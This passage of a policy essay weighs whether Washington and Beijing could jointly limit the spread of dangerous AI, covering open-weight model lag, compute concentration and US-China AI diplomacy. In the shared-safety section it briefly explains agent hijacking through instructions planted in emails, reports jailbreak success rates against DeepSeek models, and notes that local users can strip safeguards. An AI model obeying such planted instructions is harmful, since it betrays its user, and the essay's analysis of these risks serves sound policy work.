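Outsiders don't currently need to train their own model, because they can download one that is a few months behind the best public proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight release and the first public proprietary model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap to the true frontier could be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

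The lag is longer for cyberattacks, which matter more to arms control than general ability. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

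Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This differs from teaching a model to refuse, because a user can't extract knowledge the model never acquired. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

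Developers in other countries have not kept up with those in the US and China. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight models in which the French company Mistral appears twice in 2023 and every later entry is American or Chinese. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A country far behind the leaders can evidently still build a model and publish how it was made.

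### What Washington and Beijing could control between them

This concentration is the best reply to the claim about spread. If nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from two countries, two governments could stop most of the releases that matter. Beijing's cooperation would matter most. Mozilla found that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, were Chinese open-weight models.

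China has begun to build the legal means to limit the spread of AI. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption reflects the difficulty that nobody can recall published weights. The licensing rule could matter more for new models, because even a simplified process would let Beijing refuse a licence. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so the draft looks more like a reserve power than a decision to stop open release.

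The two governments may not want to use such a power. Supporters of the two-state model can point out that both nuclear superpowers wanted to prevent proliferation for selfish reasons, and that Washington and Beijing have similar reasons to fear a terrorist with a capable model. But restricting open models would require each government to give up a commercial advantage that neither superpower had from spreading nuclear weapons. Chinese AI firms gain users and influence from open release, and American firms have begun to compete with them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

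Compute is a second point of control, and it too is concentrated. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%. Gomes cites figures based on where AI clusters are located rather than who owns them, with about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Nobody else could easily carry out the largest training runs without the two governments noticing.

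These percentages are reassuring about the frontier but much less so about a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If a tenth of that is outside both countries, it amounts to two million chips, and the shrunken training run in the example above would need 800. According to Gomes, a smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, which is at least 4,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Epoch also estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so inspectors who watched only those companies would miss most of it.

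Running a finished model takes even less. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network, a full run with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for a closed model from Anthropic. Controls on large data centres would not affect this kind of use.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose a cartel that would not depend on a scarce material. Leading states and firms would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and companies would comply to win government business and avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. These incentives could restrain companies, but they would not restrain a group that downloads a model and has nothing to sell.

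So if both governments stopped open releases above some level of danger, it could take others several years to reach that level instead of a few months. The governments could not prevent others from reaching it eventually. Kissinger and Allison hoped for more, but a few years might be enough to patch critical software or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Horowitz and Kahn say export controls raise the same policy question of how to use the extra time.

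### Whether shared safety work would help

Some supporters of cooperation propose less drastic measures than stopping releases. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Knight and Singer want the two countries to share methods for testing models and building safeguards while keeping their models' inner workings secret. They cite the weaknesses of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1-0528, which followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard techniques for bypassing safeguards drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models.

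Knight and Singer credit the figures to US government research. The figures match CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in which the twelvefold figure concerned agent hijacking. In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for somebody else. The victim is the model's user, who has good reason to want better safeguards and would leave them on. American and Chinese engineers could therefore reduce this risk together, even in open-weight models.

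The 94% figure concerns users who want harmful answers themselves, and better safeguards would do less to stop them. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to techniques for getting such answers than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. Shared safety work would stop careless misuse and protect ordinary users, but it would not keep a published model from a capable terrorist group, which is what the many-actors objection is about.

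Knight and Singer show that Beijing recognizes the risk of dangerous AI spreading. China's safety framework of September 2025 warns that open-source foundation models make it easier for misuse to spread, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the 18 models it tested. Joint testing could help the two governments agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish. They would need that agreement before they could commit to withholding one.

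### Whether restricting open models could backfire

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions could make the world less safe. Most countries can't train advanced models, and open weights let them use AI without depending on a few foreign cloud companies. If the leading powers cut off that supply and offer nothing in its place, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, smuggled chips and providers that regulators can't reach. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI. He would rather build controls into chips, so that the hardware could attest to what it is running, and have an international institution with IAEA-like functions oversee those controls.

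Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the danger. A hospital that moves to an unapproved provider is harder to supervise but no more likely to make a weapon. Gomes also concedes that some actors would keep evading oversight even if they had good legal alternatives, and these are the actors a nonproliferation policy is meant to stop. His own remedy depends on the chip supply chain, and he admits that older hardware without the new controls is a problem. The remedy would probably need the United States and China to agree to it before anyone else.

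His argument does count against a general ban. Farmers, hospitals and small governments rarely need a model that can find flaws in critical software, so a deal could allow most open models and restrict only those that test above a set level of danger. The two governments would have to set that level before a model crossed it, since they could do nothing about the weights once they were released.

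## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what it shows

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI since November 2023, and those three years of diplomacy are a test of the two-state model. If Kissinger and Allison were right, two governments that fear the same dangers should move from talking to setting limits. If the many-actors objection is right, the two governments should find it much easier to agree about their own armed forces than about companies or published AI models.

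| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Does it limit anything? | Can either side verify it? | Does it cover companies or open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | To hold government talks on AI risks | No | Nothing to verify | No |
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing | No | Nothing to verify | No |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, one military use | No | No |
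| May 2026, Beijing | To open a new government dialogue on AI | No | Nothing to verify | No |
| September 2026, Washington | A continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No | No | Only as sources of information |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | By the American account, humans should take part in major military decisions | Yes, military use | No | No |

### The first talks, 2023–2024

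On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi held the meeting that Kissinger and Allison had called for. They agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI, but they did not announce the advisory group of scientists the article proposed.

Officials met in Geneva the following May but made no progress. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Their public disagreement was about how the two states were treating each other, not about whether either could answer for its companies' conduct.

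The presidents achieved more in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats this statement as the forerunner of later Chinese language on human control. It committed Washington to nothing new, because the Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to see whether software has taken over a step that an officer used to perform. And since only governments can launch nuclear weapons, the statement does not show whether two states can control what companies build.

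### A dialogue and an alert channel

The next agreement came 18 months later, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and their governments decided to open a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good reason for Washington to attend, though it may also make Chinese officials careful about what they disclose.

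The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said it took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Lonergan describes a meeting that month between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

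Trump and Xi adopted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same measures but called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump prefers that term for AI.

The channel could help in a crisis. If an American model broke into a Chinese network by accident, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But neither government's wording defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and the agreement does not require developers to tell their governments about accidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve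 American leadership.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Of all the items in the diplomacy so far, this one relates most closely to what companies do, but a developer need not use a testing method just because two governments have discussed it.

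The presidents met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised session of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one, and neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers an interview Bessent gave the next day.

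The two governments' accounts of the presidents' own conversation don't match either. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this a major achievement. In the Chinese account, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military operations, or Trump agreeing to anything on AI. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so Beijing was willing to publicise some results.

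Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the commitment uncertain. He spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", then of launching a "major military operation". Software that picks the target for a single drone would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not under the other two. Even the broadest version might have little effect if the human involved is an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations with no time to check them.

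Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did publish a joint declaration that day. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons, but it has no clause on AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The last stage of Kissinger and Allison's plan, an international framework with its own agency, looks even more distant. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

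### Bessent's protocol on non-state actors

The best evidence for the two-state model is Bessent's call for a US–China protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, rather than anything the presidents have agreed. Kissinger and Allison based their plan on this shared fear of third parties. Outside critics object to bilateral talks on the grounds that AI will spread, but one of the chief negotiators now raises the same problem and wants the talks to deal with it.

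The aim is harder to put into practice for AI than for nuclear weapons. A rule against giving warheads to non-state actors is simple, because only states are supposed to have them. But the companies that build frontier models are non-state actors, and so are nearly all their customers. A protocol would therefore have to distinguish a bank or a hospital from a criminal group. In practice, the companies would have to do this by checking their customers and protecting against theft. Any such promise would again depend on how well each government supervises its companies.

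Customer checks are also useless once a company publishes a model's weights, so the protocol would need a rule on publishing weights. Neither government has announced one. The closest Chinese statement is Xi's remark in September, quoted by Lonergan, that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

A rule on publication would be fairly easy to verify, unlike most proposals for AI arms control. Inspectors would have to enter a data centre to learn what a company is training, but anyone can see what it has released. Secret transfers and thefts would remain hard to detect. Still, the two governments could monitor a ban on open release above an agreed level of capability without trusting each other much, if they could agree on how to measure capability. They may not want such a ban, because their companies gain from open models.

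### Lonergan's classification

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

She is right about September. The two statements on human control, in Lima and (if Bessent's account is accurate) in Shenzhen, do restrict how a state may use AI, so they count as arms control if the definition is broad enough to include tacit restraint. But they apply to armed forces and would not restrict the development or release of models.

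A defender of the two-state model could answer that nuclear arms control also began with a communications link. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, signed the ban on atmospheric tests less than two months later, and limited missile defences in 1972. On this view, an alert channel is about as much as one would expect by 2026.

The test ban followed quickly partly because each side could check it from a distance. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders. The treaty left out underground tests, which are harder to detect, after the two governments failed to agree on inspections. So the hotline is encouraging mainly for limits that each side can observe from outside, such as a rule on published weights, and much less so for limits on training. Kissinger and Allison also warned that negotiators would not have the decades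 for AI that nuclear diplomacy took, and three years have passed since their article without any limit on a frontier model.

### Sheehan's alternative: each country acts at home

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes doing without binding agreements for now. Under his plan, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would happen inside the two countries. The governments would use diplomacy to share warnings about new threats, as well as methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover novel pathogens or evade an operator's control.

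Sharing a test for a capability can sometimes help others build that capability. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability in each case. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

He does not ask either government to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can't take their word for it, but over several meetings they can usually tell whether the Chinese have thought hard about it. Without that knowledge, each country's leaders will assume the other has abandoned safety to win, and will be tempted to do the same.

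Under Sheehan's approach, Washington would not promise Beijing anything on behalf of OpenAI or Google, so a company's bad behavior could not put Washington in breach of an agreement. This avoids part of the objection about companies, but Washington would still have to regulate them, and if it can't do that for a treaty, it is unlikely to do it well without one. China has an advantage here because it already requires developers to register and test models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from this system without copying its controls on speech.

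His approach is less useful against the spread of models, because part of the harm from a published model falls on other countries. Suppose that a company in each country wants to publish a model. Publication is worth 10 to the home country, and misuse of the model does 6 worth of harm to each country. A government that considers only its own interest will allow publication, because 10 is more than 6. If both governments do so, each country gains 10 from its own model and loses 12 from misuse of both, which leaves it 2 worse off than if neither company had published. Both countries would benefit from a deal to withhold the models, but neither has a reason to withhold its own without one.

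The numbers are invented, and they change with the type of danger. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the expected damage at home might be well over 10, and each government would have enough reason to stop its own company. Parallel action could work against the worst dangers if governments recognise them in time. It is weakest where most of the victims are foreign, as when criminals use one country's models to attack another country's networks. Bessent already complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in this way. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

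### Rivalry as an explanation for slow progress

None of this shows that the number of actors has held the talks back. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site, raised an objection in 2023 that offers another explanation: Washington wanted China's help while denying it chips. Beijing had already retaliated against the chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

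This explanation fits much of what followed. American restrictions were one of China's main complaints in Geneva. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to test the détente. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but relying on a lead makes it hard to ask a rival for joint restraint.

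Rivalry is only part of the explanation. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow. Export controls conflict more directly with arms control in AI, because China needs the chips that Washington withholds to build the systems under discussion. Washington could trade chips for restraint, but Sheehan rejects this because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. He would have Washington walk away if Beijing wanted only such a trade. He is probably right about research and testing, but his argument is weaker for a promise not to publish certain models, since Washington could see whether Beijing had kept it. Holding the first dialogue inside trade negotiations at least put the two subjects in front of the same officials.

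We can't tell from the diplomatic record how much of the delay is due to rivalry and how much to the number of actors. The two governments have made commitments only about military uses, which their armed forces control, as we would expect if the objection were right. But those were also the easiest commitments for two rivals to make. The governments have not yet tried and failed to agree on rules for companies or open-weight models. The evidence for the objection would be stronger if Washington and Beijing settled their dispute over chips, negotiated seriously about open release, and still could not make a rule work.
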